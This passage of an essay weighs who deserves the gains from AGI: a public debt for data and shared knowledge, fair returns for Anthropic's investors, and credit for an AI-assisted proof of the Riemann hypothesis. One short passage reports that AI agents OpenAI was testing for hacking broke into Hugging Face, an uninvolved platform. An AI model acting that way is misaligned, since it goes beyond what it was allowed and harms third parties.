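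It is also hard to believe that everyone contributed to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider fishers, young children and people on remote islands as possible exceptions. They reply first that humanity may own natural resources in common, so everyone has a claim when a company uses them. Their second reply is that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the most practical way to repay all the contributors is to pay everybody. That is a sensible rule for running a fund, but it doesn't show that young children or people on remote islands deserve anything for helping to build AI.

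Nozick challenged step 4 in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that your neighbors set up a loudspeaker system and take turns running it, each providing a day of music, news or stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window for months, and now your turn has come. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day if you never agreed to the scheme, because people can't force benefits on you and then demand something in return.

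Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this covers only passive benefits, which arrive automatically. A benefit is active if someone deliberately uses the shared good to get value from it. An AI company benefits actively from the web because it collects all the material it can find there and builds a product from it.

The distinction answers Nozick's example, but active use doesn't seem to be enough to create a debt. A cook who reads hundreds of free recipes online and then opens a restaurant is also using public knowledge deliberately and for profit, yet hardly anyone thinks the cook owes the public a share of the takings. Whether use creates a debt depends on whether people already follow a norm of giving back. Science has such a norm, but it is much less clear that the rest of the web does.

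Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that Nozick was writing about debts that others may enforce, so a company might have a duty of fairness to contribute even if it would be wrong to make it pay. A duty of that kind is too weak to justify a tax. A stronger reply to Nozick is that the companies want the state to stop people from copying their models, and most people never agreed to that either. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that property rights impose duties on everyone else, and that it is hard to explain how one party can create such duties by inventing something. Leaving a model alone does burden people less than paying a tax, as a follower of Nozick could say, but when a society is choosing its rules from the start, its members can reasonably ask for something in return for respecting a company's ownership.

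Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's other four arguments don't depend on who contributed to AI. They are based on human rights, the good that sharing would do, the luck of where people are born, and injustice in the world economy.

### Data as common land

Furendal reaches a similar conclusion by considering only data. He distinguishes works that people made on purpose from the data they generate by being online. The artist Greg Rutkowski, for example, posted fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions, and in 2022 users noticed that AI image generators often imitated his style. A licensing scheme could pay artists like him, but it would do little for people whose data has value only in bulk. Some companies help people sell their personal data, but most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month.

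Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons that companies have enclosed, as landowners once fenced off common fields. In the late 1700s, Thomas Paine argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so people who made part of it private owed everyone else compensation. He proposed giving everyone a sum of money when they turned 21. If the digital commons is similar, you have a claim as one of its owners, even if you never posted anything.

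However, Furendal concludes that this supports compensation but not necessarily collective ownership of AI companies. A landowner who properly compensates the villagers for the field can keep it, and a basic income or a grant like Paine's might be enough compensation. He thinks the best case for collective ownership is that private AI companies could become powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions. That danger would be the same if the companies had written all their training data themselves.

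The obvious objection to comparing data with land is that villagers lose a field when it is fenced, while data remains available after a company copies it. Furendal considers a sceptic who compares AI companies to people who build a hydroelectric plant on a river. The sceptic argues that the builders own the electricity because they did the work, and that the water is still available to anyone else who wants to build a plant.

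He replies that companies could get so much value so cheaply only once. They had already used most of the good human text, AI-written pages were filling the web, and AI threatened the income of the news sites whose articles had helped to train it. The scarcity claim looks weaker than it did when he made it in 2024, since labs now get much of their training material from their own models. The harm to news sites is a better reason for payment, but it supports compensating them for lost income rather than giving them a share of AI revenue. Similarly, if a hydroelectric plant kills the fish downstream, its owner owes the fishermen for the fish, not a share of the electricity sales.

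A debt for using data must therefore rest on fairness, because there is little or no loss to compensate. Similarly, a passenger who dodges the fare on a half-empty train costs the railway almost nothing but still takes advantage of everyone who paid. The comparison with data works best where others carried a burden and expected users to do the same.

Many contributors to the commons had no such expectation. CERN gave away the software for the web, volunteers wrote Wikipedia, and scientists published papers for anyone to use. A person who gives something away can hope for gratitude but can't demand payment later. Furendal replies that much of the giving was uninformed. Programmers have answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to their answers, it cited terms of service that made the answers its property. Most of the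 writers had accepted those terms before most people had heard of training data.

A gift is still a gift if the giver didn't know what it would be worth. If you give away an old chair that turns out to be a valuable antique, you can't demand half the sale price. The programmers have a better complaint if their answers helped to train a system that then took work from them. The objection that people gave their work away is strongest for research and software released for any use, which covers a large part of what AI companies relied on. It is weaker for things people wrote for one another on a forum, and it doesn't apply to books that companies copied without permission.

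### Houses, refrigerators and books

The law professor Ilya Somin thinks that if relying on humanity's knowledge were a reason to confiscate half of an AI company, it would be a reason to confiscate almost anything. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, he points out that your house, car and refrigerator all depend on knowledge that other people discovered, and that his own writing on democracy draws on ideas from ancient Greece.

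A defender of the view that using shared knowledge creates a debt can reply that people can owe a return on something without forfeiting it. Governments already tax houses and book royalties without claiming to own them. Simon accepted the general version of the argument and applied it to every income in the country, including his own.

Somin's examples still raise the question of why AI companies should owe more than builders do. The best answer is that competition keeps builders from charging extra for shared knowledge. The Romans knew how to make concrete, and so does every builder today, so the benefit of that knowledge goes to the people who buy houses. An AI company with few rivals may be able to keep some of the benefit of shared knowledge as excess profit, but so may a drug company or a search engine. Somin's objection therefore succeeds against a claim that singles out AI because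 it was built on human knowledge, but it is much weaker against a claim on excess profit in any industry.

He adds that authors should sue companies that used their work illegally, because a public stake would give the money to the government and none of it to the authors. That is right for authors who can identify their books, but it doesn't help the millions of people whose writing mattered only in combination with everyone else's.

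Truth on the Market's *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* objects that public data doesn't create public ownership, because data becomes valuable only when skilled people turn it into something useful. This is a good reason to reject the claim that the public owns everything AI produces, but developers' skill doesn't cancel any debt they owe to the people who created the data.

### Whether the companies have already repaid the public

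Even if using shared knowledge creates a debt, AI companies may already be paying it. They pay wages and taxes, and they sell products for less than those products are worth to buyers.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep 7% of the gains from new technology as excess profit, and that this profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals catch up. As NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) describes, he studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to see whether new technology mostly raised profits or lowered prices.

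Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to society. The innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $4.5 million in the third. Over ten years, the innovator keeps about $31 million out of $1 billion, or about 3%. The share is smaller over longer periods, and Nordhaus's overall estimate is 2.2%.

The 2.2% figure is an average, and industries differ widely. A drug company with a strong patent can keep a large part of the gains, while weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public, keep very little. Nordhaus used his estimate to question the technology boom of the late 1990s. Shares in computer, software and telecommunications companies gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created. At the usual rate, the gain should have been about $400 billion. Investors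 who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion must expect either that it will keep much more than 2.2% of the gains it creates or that those gains will be enormous.

So far, consumers seem to be getting most of the value of AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They calculated that the average user would want $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, so users appear to get over 90% of the combined amount. Collis calculated a share of about 93% for 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the gains at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since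 March came from new users, and the average valuation fell slightly.

Individual answers varied widely around the average. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. These figures come from a survey, and people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't subtract harms such as lost skills, and they left out sales to businesses, which bring in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

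In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Customers leave easily, with between 20% and 45% of subscribers still paying a year later, depending on the provider. Egan and colleagues expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the surplus unless one provider becomes much better than the rest. A company that reached AGI years before its rivals would be in that position, so we can't infer from today's market how much it would keep.

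In the hypothetical year described earlier, the surplus was $740 billion, of which users got $500 billion. With one lab, the commons' Shapley value was 38.3% of the surplus, or about $284 billion. The public has already received more than that share if users' gains count as repayment. Otherwise, the companies owe more than the $240 billion in dispute.

Users' gains should probably count for something, but the users and the contributors are often different people. In late 2025, 44% of American adults didn't use generative AI, and about two billion people have no internet access. An illustrator may lose more work to image generators than she gains from a chatbot. Giving everyone a small benefit doesn't settle any larger debt owed to particular contributors.

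Wages don't repay the debt for shared knowledge either, since they pay employees for their current work. Taxes more plausibly count as repayment. Simon counted them, since half of his proposed 70% tax would have paid for existing government programs.

### How much, and to whom

People who accept the argument still disagree widely about how much is owed. Simon would have taken most of everyone's income. One of Alperovitz's suggestions was a yearly tax of 2% on the wealth of the richest 5% of American households. He accepts that people need incentives but thinks Gates would have built Microsoft even if he could have kept only $1 billion. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone has a claim to something significant but don't specify how much.

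The amount depends on what the payment is for. If it is meant to maintain the commons, it could be small. The foundation behind Wikipedia spends roughly $200 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the $284 billion in the example. If it is a fee, it should equal what the companies would have paid if the contributors had been able to bargain as a group, and nobody knows that figure. If it is meant to match the public's contribution, someone has to decide how to group the contributors, which can double or halve the amount.

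It is also unclear whether the companies would owe one nation or all of humanity. Simon wrote about shared ownership within one country and set aside justice between countries, though much of the knowledge he had in mind came from abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, but his proposed fund would belong to the United States. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* supports his tax but stresses that the training material came from around the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so paying only them would leave out most of the people whose work created the debt.

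A country has its own claim to a return on what its taxpayers supplied, such as early research grants or tax breaks for data centers. Writing and published science came from all over the world, so the return on those should be shared more widely. If the companies paid out the whole disputed $240 billion, it would come to about $700 for each American or $29 for each person in the world. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and for them $29 would be more than nine days' income.

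## Working out a fair return for investors' risk

Investors can object that some of the $240 billion only looks like excess profit. Most risky ventures fail, so an investor who backs twenty may need the profit from one to cover the losses on the rest.

### What investors supply

If an engineer finds the fault in a training run that her colleagues had given up on, the model works because of her. An investor's contribution is easier to replace, because anyone else's dollar would buy the same chips. Investors therefore earn a market price for their capital, as electricity suppliers do for power, but supplying capital is a weak reason for deserving more than that.

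Investors also wait for their money and risk losing it. Both are burdens, so anyone who thinks income should compensate people for their burdens will want to pay investors for bearing them. But that payment depends on how heavy the burdens were, not on how well the lab did.

An investor's best claim to an extra return is judgment. Someone who studied a dozen labs in 2021 and backed the right one when others refused did work like the engineer's. But judgment is hard to tell from connections. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, joined Anthropic's first funding round that year. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*, traces the investment to Cami Clark, whom Schmidt had once dated. She introduced him to Dario Amodei, her future husband and Anthropic's future chief executive. Schmidt still had to decide that the company was worth tens of millions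 of dollars, but most people never had the opportunity to make that decision.

One person may also supply the judgment while others supply the money. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a record of the company's funding rounds, lists Sam Bankman-Fried as an investor in the second round. He may have shown good judgment by backing Anthropic early. But in 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and prosecutors said he had bought the Anthropic stake with customers' money. The customers supplied the capital and unknowingly bore the risk, so any reward for either should have gone to them.

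### The break-even multiple

Suppose you can earn 10% a year on your savings. After ten years, each dollar becomes $2.59. A lab offers you a different deal, in which you get M dollars for each dollar if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the deal pays p × M on average. With a required yearly return of r over t years, it matches your savings when

M = (1 + r)^t ÷ p

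At a 10% annual return over ten years, the break-even multiple is about 52 if the lab has a 5% chance of success, 100 if the chance is 2.6%, and 259 if it is 1%. OpenAI once limited its first investors to a multiple of 100.

Putting venture investors' target return into the formula counts the risk of failure twice. These investors often aim for 30% a year, partly because many of their companies fail, but dividing by p already accounts for failure. With a 5% chance of success, a 30% return gives a multiple of 276, which is too high.

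Investors also don't always lose everything when a company fails. Forge Global's record shows that Anthropic's early investors had the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone bought the company cheaply. If investors recover 50 cents on the dollar after a failure, the break-even multiple at a 5% chance of success falls from 52 to about 42.

The required return should be lower for investors who spread their money. A fund that backs 100 labs, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. It mainly needs a premium for risks that hit all the labs together, such as a collapse in demand for AI.

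Few employees can spread their risk this way, because their salary and their shares depend on the same company. Cameron reports that Anthropic's staff held options and other equity worth nearly $250 billion at the offering price. An engineer who gave up half her salary for options may have risked far more of her own comfort than a billionaire who invested $20 million, which would give her a stronger claim per dollar if we pay people for sacrifice.

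### What Anthropic's investors made

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its first round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Forge Global gives a share price of $2.57 and a company value of $623 million, while Osmonbekov cites an estimate of $461 million for the company's value. The investors' return depends only on the share price.

Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, as the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported, so the first investors paid about 26 cents per share in today's shares. The public offering price of $83 was 323 times that. By December 3 the shares had reached $121.04, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026). That is 471 times what the first investors paid.

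Some much larger figures measure the growth of the company rather than of an investor's money. Osmonbekov, for example, notes that at a value of $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth more than 4,300 times as much as in 2021. An investor's return is lower because Anthropic kept issuing shares to raise funds and pay staff. By the offering, it had more than seven times as many shares as after the first round, adjusted for the split, so an investor who started with 1% and bought no more would have ended up with about 0.13%.

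| Round | Price in today's shares | Multiple at $83 | Multiple at $121.04 | Chance of success that makes the $83 return fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.26 | 323 | 471 | 0.5% |
| May 2023 | $1.12 | 74 | 108 | 1.9% |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | 15 | 22 | 8% |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 34% |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 74% |

The last column applies the formula to the time between each round and the offering, assuming investors require a return of 10% a year and get nothing back if the investment fails.

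The growth figures given earlier for Anthropic's investors ignored dilution, which lowers their returns. The company's value rose about 24 times between the March 2025 round and the offering, but investors in that round made about 15 times their money, as Faisal (2026) also reports in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*. John (2026), in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*, describes a gain of about 16 times for another backer, and The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms are in line for ten times their money or more.

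An 8% chance of success seems too low for a company that investors already valued at $61.5 billion. Faisal points out that Anthropic was then behind OpenAI, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released a strong rival model. Notable Capital, one of the March 2025 investors, put in about 10% of the American part of its fund, and losing that would have been painful but not ruinous. If the chance of success was 40%, a fair return was about three times the investment, and most of the fifteenfold return was excess.

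### Who estimates the odds

For Anthropic's first investors, a return of 323 times their investment was fair only if the company's chance of success in May 2021 was about 1 in 190. Our estimate of that chance depends on which companies we compare Anthropic with.

The venture firm Correlation Ventures studied more than 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that only about 0.4% returned at least fifty times the money invested. That is about 1 in 250, so 1 in 190 would be generous for a typical startup. But Anthropic's founders had held senior jobs at OpenAI, and probably no more than a few dozen well-funded companies were trying to build general language models. If Anthropic's chance was 1 in 30, the break-even multiple was about 51. The investors' $124 million should then have become about $6 billion, but at the offering price it had become $40 billion.

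Once a lab succeeds, its investors have a motive to remember the investment as a long shot, while people who want to tax them have a motive to remember it as a sure thing. Better evidence of the risk comes from before the outcome was known, such as the forecasts an investor gave to partners or the terms that other investors refused.

The all-or-nothing bet also leaves out the outcomes in between. Suppose an investor in 2021 saw a 20% chance of making ten times her money by late 2026. That chance gave her an expected $2 for each dollar invested, more than the $1.69 she needed to earn 10% a year. She would have invested even with no hope of a 323-fold return, so any gain beyond tenfold was more than it took to persuade her. An investor who thought a tenfold gain much less likely would have needed the chance of a larger one.

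What the early investors deserve shouldn't change from day to day. *Anthropic (NASDAQ: ANT) Stock’s 49% Rebound Puts It At Center Of AI Market Debate* (Scott, 2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 after the offering. Between that low and the close on December 3, the first investors' multiple rose from 287 to 471, although nothing they had done in 2021 had changed.

### Money that came late

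The public offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), about 750 times as large as the first round. If reward depended only on the amount invested, these buyers would deserve far more than Tallinn and Schmidt.

However, very little of the late money had paid for anything yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that before the offering the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so investors had covered about $10 billion of its costs and revenue from customers had covered the rest. The late money may help pay for AGI, but it didn't pay for the models that made the shares worth $83. Someone who buys shares from another investor on the stock exchange gives the lab no money.

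Late investors do take a risk. Osmonbekov cites an estimate that Anthropic would need yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to justify a valuation of $2 trillion. A buyer at $83 could lose most of their money and has little prospect of an enormous gain to make up for that risk, because a hundredfold rise would make the company worth $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) told investors that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anyone who bought shares on those terms has no claim to the largest profit the company could have made.

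### Winning a fair gamble

An investor might reject all this arithmetic and argue that whoever wins a fair gamble deserves the winnings, however large. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, which comes from risks people didn't choose to take. If two friends each bet $100 on a coin toss, both preferred the chance of winning to keeping their money. Making the winner return the winnings would deny both of them the bet they chose. Kershnar's view has the same appeal, because it holds that capitalists deserve their losses as well as their profits.

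The opposing view is that luck can't make one person more deserving than another. The earlier example of a lab that lost the race to AGI because of a fire applies to investors too. If two investors did the same research and put the same sum into equally promising labs, they deserve the same amount, even if a fire ruined one of the labs.

That argument seems right about desert, but it doesn't show that the public should get the money. If both investors deserve the same, the loser has at least as good a claim to the winner's gains as a stranger does. The loser gave up that claim by accepting the bet. This suggests that winning a fair gamble entitles an investor to the gains without making them deserved, just as we let lottery winners keep a jackpot we don't think they earned.

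Even if investors are entitled to their winnings, that entitlement depends on the gamble being fair, and people should be able to join a fair gamble on similar terms. American law generally keeps early private funding rounds closed to people without high incomes or substantial wealth. Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a model in which people around the world could buy shares in AGI companies, which would open the gamble to more people. But the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person. He replies that most realistic alternatives would give them even less. That is a good argument for selling the shares widely, but doing so wouldn't help people who had no money to invest.

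In a fair gamble, the players also risk only what belongs to them. AI developers can put other people in danger too.

### Danger to people who never invested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to deal with the break-in.

When a developer damages someone's property, the victim can demand compensation. It is harder to say what a developer owes for a risk of harm that never occurs. Suppose a lab builds AGI by running a 1% risk of a disaster that would have cost outsiders $1 trillion, and the disaster doesn't happen. If its investors want hundreds of times their money because they might have lost it, they are asking to be paid for a loss that never happened. By the same reasoning, the lab owes the public $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion) for the loss the public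 might have suffered, though the investors may argue that they owe nothing because nobody was hurt.

American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, exposing each of 340 million Americans to a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $13 per person, or $4.4 billion. A one-in-a-thousand risk costs $4.4 trillion, almost three times what Anthropic was worth at its offering. Experts' estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by more than a factor of a thousand, so deducting the cost of this risk from investors' returns could make little difference or could wipe out every investor's gain. Regulators' figures also come mostly from small risks that people accept for higher pay, whereas nobody asked the public to accept the risk from AI.

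Developers can object that everyone imposes risks on others. Drivers do it every day, and we don't charge them for trips that harm no one. But most people endangered by cars also benefit from them, and drivers have to carry insurance. AI users also benefit, which should reduce what the lab owes them. People who never use AI face the risk without those gains, like pedestrians in a town where few residents drive.

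A developer might also argue that a rival would have taken the same risk anyway. If so, the developer added little danger, but it probably also added little benefit, since the rival would have built AGI too. A founder who wants credit for bringing AGI forward by two years also has to accept responsibility for bringing the danger forward.

Whether a reckless developer who got lucky deserves less, or merely owes a payment, depends on what makes someone deserve a reward. If only results count, the developer still deserves the reward for a good result but separately owes a payment for the risk. If merit matters, as Mulligan thinks, recklessness weakens the developer's claim to the reward. In his example, a lucky oil buyer didn't deserve his pay, even though he had risked only his company's money.

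This argument can also favor developers who reduce danger. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* that Anthropic's founders kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race. Forge Global notes that Anthropic later paused training of its next model for more than a month over security concerns. By the same regulators' figure, a lab that halved a one-in-a-thousand risk to every American would provide a benefit worth $2.2 trillion. A careful developer could therefore deserve much more than a careless one that built an equally useful system.

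It is hard to judge what would have happened without the careful developer. It made everyone safer if a reckless lab would have taken its place, but it may have made everyone less safe if its entry into the market pushed the others to hurry. Anthropic's founders gave up a head start by holding Claude back, but this may have reduced the danger very little because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the most advanced AI development on its own, and that its business plan depends on AI that helps to improve itself.

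A claim to have reduced risk therefore needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that success was unlikely, preferably an estimate made before the outcome by someone with no shares in the company. Any credit belongs first to the people who chose caution when it was costly. An investor who supported the delay knowing it could cost money has earned some of that credit, but someone who bought the shares four years later has not.

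## Turning a deserved reward into a founding share

Suppose we conclude that the people who built and financed the first AGI deserve $2 trillion between them. We still have to decide what form the reward should take and how long it should last.

### A sum or a percentage

If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, the group could receive either $2 trillion or a lasting claim to 0.4% of all wealth, which would initially be worth the same. If wealth then grows a hundredfold, to $50,000 trillion, the group would have only 0.004% of the total if it had kept the $2 trillion in cash, but $200 trillion if it had taken the percentage.

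Nobody would keep $2 trillion in cash. Like the earlier group with 10% of all wealth, the group could reinvest its fortune and keep its share, unless it spent more or earned less than other people. Total wealth growing by 30% a year would increase a hundredfold in about 17.5 years. If the group had to hold bonds that paid 5%, its $2 trillion would become $4.7 trillion over that time, or about 0.009% of the total. So anyone who wants the reward to remain a sum, rather than become a share of all wealth, needs a rule about how the recipients may invest it, or a tax that gradually reduces large holdings.

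The choice would hardly affect the owners' comfort. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Bostrom observes that a person with ten solar systems could satisfy most personal wants as well as a person with 1,000 galaxies. The exceptions are wants that depend on having more than other people, such as status. With the extra $198 trillion, the group would mostly gain status, influence and things in fixed supply, such as a house on a particular beach, leaving less of these for other people.

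A founding rule can also separate money from control. Bostrom describes a company with three classes of stock, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. He offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But if founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. Having built something valuable is a good reason for developers to be paid, but it gives them little claim to govern other people. Non-voting shares would let a society reward them without giving them that power.

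### How long the claim should last

Patents are a compromise between a single payment and a permanent claim. A patent usually lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years after applying, and then anyone may use it. One argument for the limit is that somebody else would probably have had the idea eventually.

A twenty-year term could be far too long for AGI. At 30% growth a year, wealth would multiply 190 times before the claim ran out. Basing the term on the lab's lead makes more sense. If a rival would have built AGI two years later, the lab would receive a percentage for two years.

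Developers can object that the world keeps benefiting from their lead even after a rival would have built AGI. If AGI comes two years early and wealth then grows by 30% a year, the world is 69% richer in every later year than it would otherwise have been, as long as growth continues at that pace. But growth has to slow eventually, if only because energy and materials run short, and then an economy that started two years later ends up about as rich. The objection therefore supports giving developers a share that shrinks over time, but not a permanent one.

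A permanent claim would also pass to people who contributed nothing. By the aboutness principle, a founder's children can't deserve money for what she did. They can argue instead that the money was hers to spend or give away. That argument is reasonable for money she could have spent on herself, but much weaker for a percentage paid to her great-great-grandchildren out of an economy she never saw.

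The public also inherits, but its claim is to equal shares of what earlier generations left, which is easier to defend than leaving $20 billion to a single child.

Ending each claim at the owner's death might not work either, because medicine could greatly extend people's lives after AGI, and companies have no natural lifespan. Ending each claim after a fixed number of years avoids both problems.

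### When AI does the research

The first lab might still claim part of what later systems produce, because its AGI helped design them. A recent mathematical proof shows how hard it is to divide credit in such cases.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he guided the work to the right starting point but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks on it and found no errors.

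The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis as the most classical and compelling of its prize problems. The prize is $1 million, but the institute hasn't decided who deserves the credit. *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says it won't pay until mathematicians have drawn enough humanly understandable knowledge from the proof. That condition requires understanding as well as discovery, which might strengthen the claims of people who explain the proof. Rubinstein has already drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems.

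The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that no human can reasonably claim responsibility for the proof. That seems too strong, because Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. But he also had help from outside Anthropic, since his timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6. The institute's rules allow it to include people who did crucial earlier work in an award, as theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, pointed out when OpenAI's models solved another of the prize problems in September.

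It is also unclear how long the proof would have taken without Claude. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft of about 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says the draft is far from ready. If it can be repaired, Claude may have brought the proof forward by only a few years. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, but they misjudged AI so badly that their date is poor evidence of when a proof would have come without it.

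Suppose that Alpöge, Claude, OpenAI's result and older number theory were all essential to the proof and each get a quarter of the credit. Claude's quarter doesn't all go to the people who built Claude, because they also relied on capital and the commons. In the earlier three-way Shapley example, the lab got 28.3% of the credit. The same share of Claude's quarter would give the lab about 7% of the credit for the proof.

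Perhaps Claude's quarter belongs to Claude. If an AI can deserve a reward, its owner doesn't deserve that reward instead, just as parents don't deserve their daughter's Olympic medal. If an AI can't deserve anything, its owner still deserves credit only for building it or paying for it. Owning a machine may entitle someone to what it produces, but being entitled to something is different from deserving it.

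The first AGI's share of the credit for later systems could shrink quickly. Suppose half of each new system's value comes from the system that designed it and half from new chips, data and experiments. After ten generations, the first AGI gets less than 0.1% of the credit. The first lab can avoid this only by arguing that the new inputs add nothing, so all the credit passes back to the first AGI. But by the same argument, the credit passes further back to the writers, scientists and taxpayers who made that AGI possible.

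AI that improves AI would raise the same question about credit inside the labs. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization needed to make AI more capable, but says nobody knows whether the proof means faster progress is coming. Counting how much of a lab's code AI writes wouldn't settle who deserves the credit. An engineer who writes no code but chooses every experiment may contribute more than the AI that runs them, while one who approves whatever the AI proposes contributes very little, even if the company's records name them as project leader. Labs that want credit for their staff should record who proposed each important idea before anyone knows which ideas will be worth trillions.

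### Paying people to build AGI

There are two reasons to pay developers and investors that don't depend on desert. One is that they might not build AGI without the money. This reason applies only before AGI exists, since an unexpected reward can't motivate work that is already finished.

A government therefore has reason to promise a large reward in advance and to break that promise later. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. Korinek and Lockwood find that, in theory, an unexpected one-time tax on existing capital does less economic damage than a continuing tax on normal returns. They still consider it impractical, partly because of this problem and partly because owners could call it expropriation.

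Investors who doubt the government's promise will demand a larger reward. Suppose they put $100 billion into a lab for five years, see a 20% chance of success and could earn 10% a year elsewhere. By the earlier break-even formula, they need about eight times their money if the lab succeeds, or $800 billion. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government will take everything after a success, they need sixteen times, or $1.6 trillion. In this example, a government that investors trust can get the same investment for half the reward.

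A moderate reward that the law sets out early may attract more investment than an enormous one that nobody expects to last. Voters might tolerate investors making eight times their money, but if investors made a thousand times their money, voters might elect a government that takes everything from those investors.

The incentive argument also assumes that we want AGI sooner. If building it quickly is dangerous, rewarding speed means paying people to do harm, so any promised reward should depend on meeting safety conditions.

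Some incentives remain after AGI, because somebody has to reinvest part of the output if the economy is to keep growing. Korinek and Lockwood compare an economy in which an AI system owns all the capital to a growing tree that society harvests. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the capital each year, because a higher tax would slow growth too much. This is a reason to keep capital invested, but the founders don't have to own it, because a public fund could reinvest the money just as well.

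### What shareholders expected

The other reason is that people have already bought shares and made plans under existing rules. Bostrom's model, in which AGI companies sell shares around the world, would strengthen their expectation that those rules will continue. In the fullest version of the model, the host government promises not to nationalize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes.

Bostrom thinks AGI companies could be unusually exposed to expropriation because their profits might be enormous, they would employ few people for their size, and the public might blame them for job losses. He therefore suggests putting the promises into laws and treaties and placing data centers in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys that keep the host country's data centers running. If enough of them withheld their keys, the data centers would stop, so the host government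 would gain much less by seizing the company.

He also wants political and economic elites to own shares, so that they have a personal reason to defend the company's property. This might well prevent a reckless seizure, but it would also give these elites a reason to resist a fair correction if the original shares turned out to be far larger than anyone deserved.

To support his view that most realistic alternatives would be more unequal, Bostrom uses a scale of inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything). He estimates that the world's stock ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. This is a good argument against calling an American takeover fair to the world. But it doesn't show that the shareholders deserve their holdings, and a fund owned equally by everyone alive would score 0.

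A government can respect investors' expectations and still tax some of their gains. Bostrom himself expects governments to tax part of the profits. Someone who buys AI shares can reasonably expect that the government won't seize them, but not that tax rates will never change. A higher tax upsets far fewer plans if the government announces it while a lab is worth $1 trillion than if it waits until the lab is worth $20 trillion and pension funds have bought in. Anyone who buys after the announcement pays a price that already reflects the tax.

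Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects that governance may need to change fundamentally after that. A shareholder relying on the model could therefore expect protection during the transition, but not a permanent percentage of the world.

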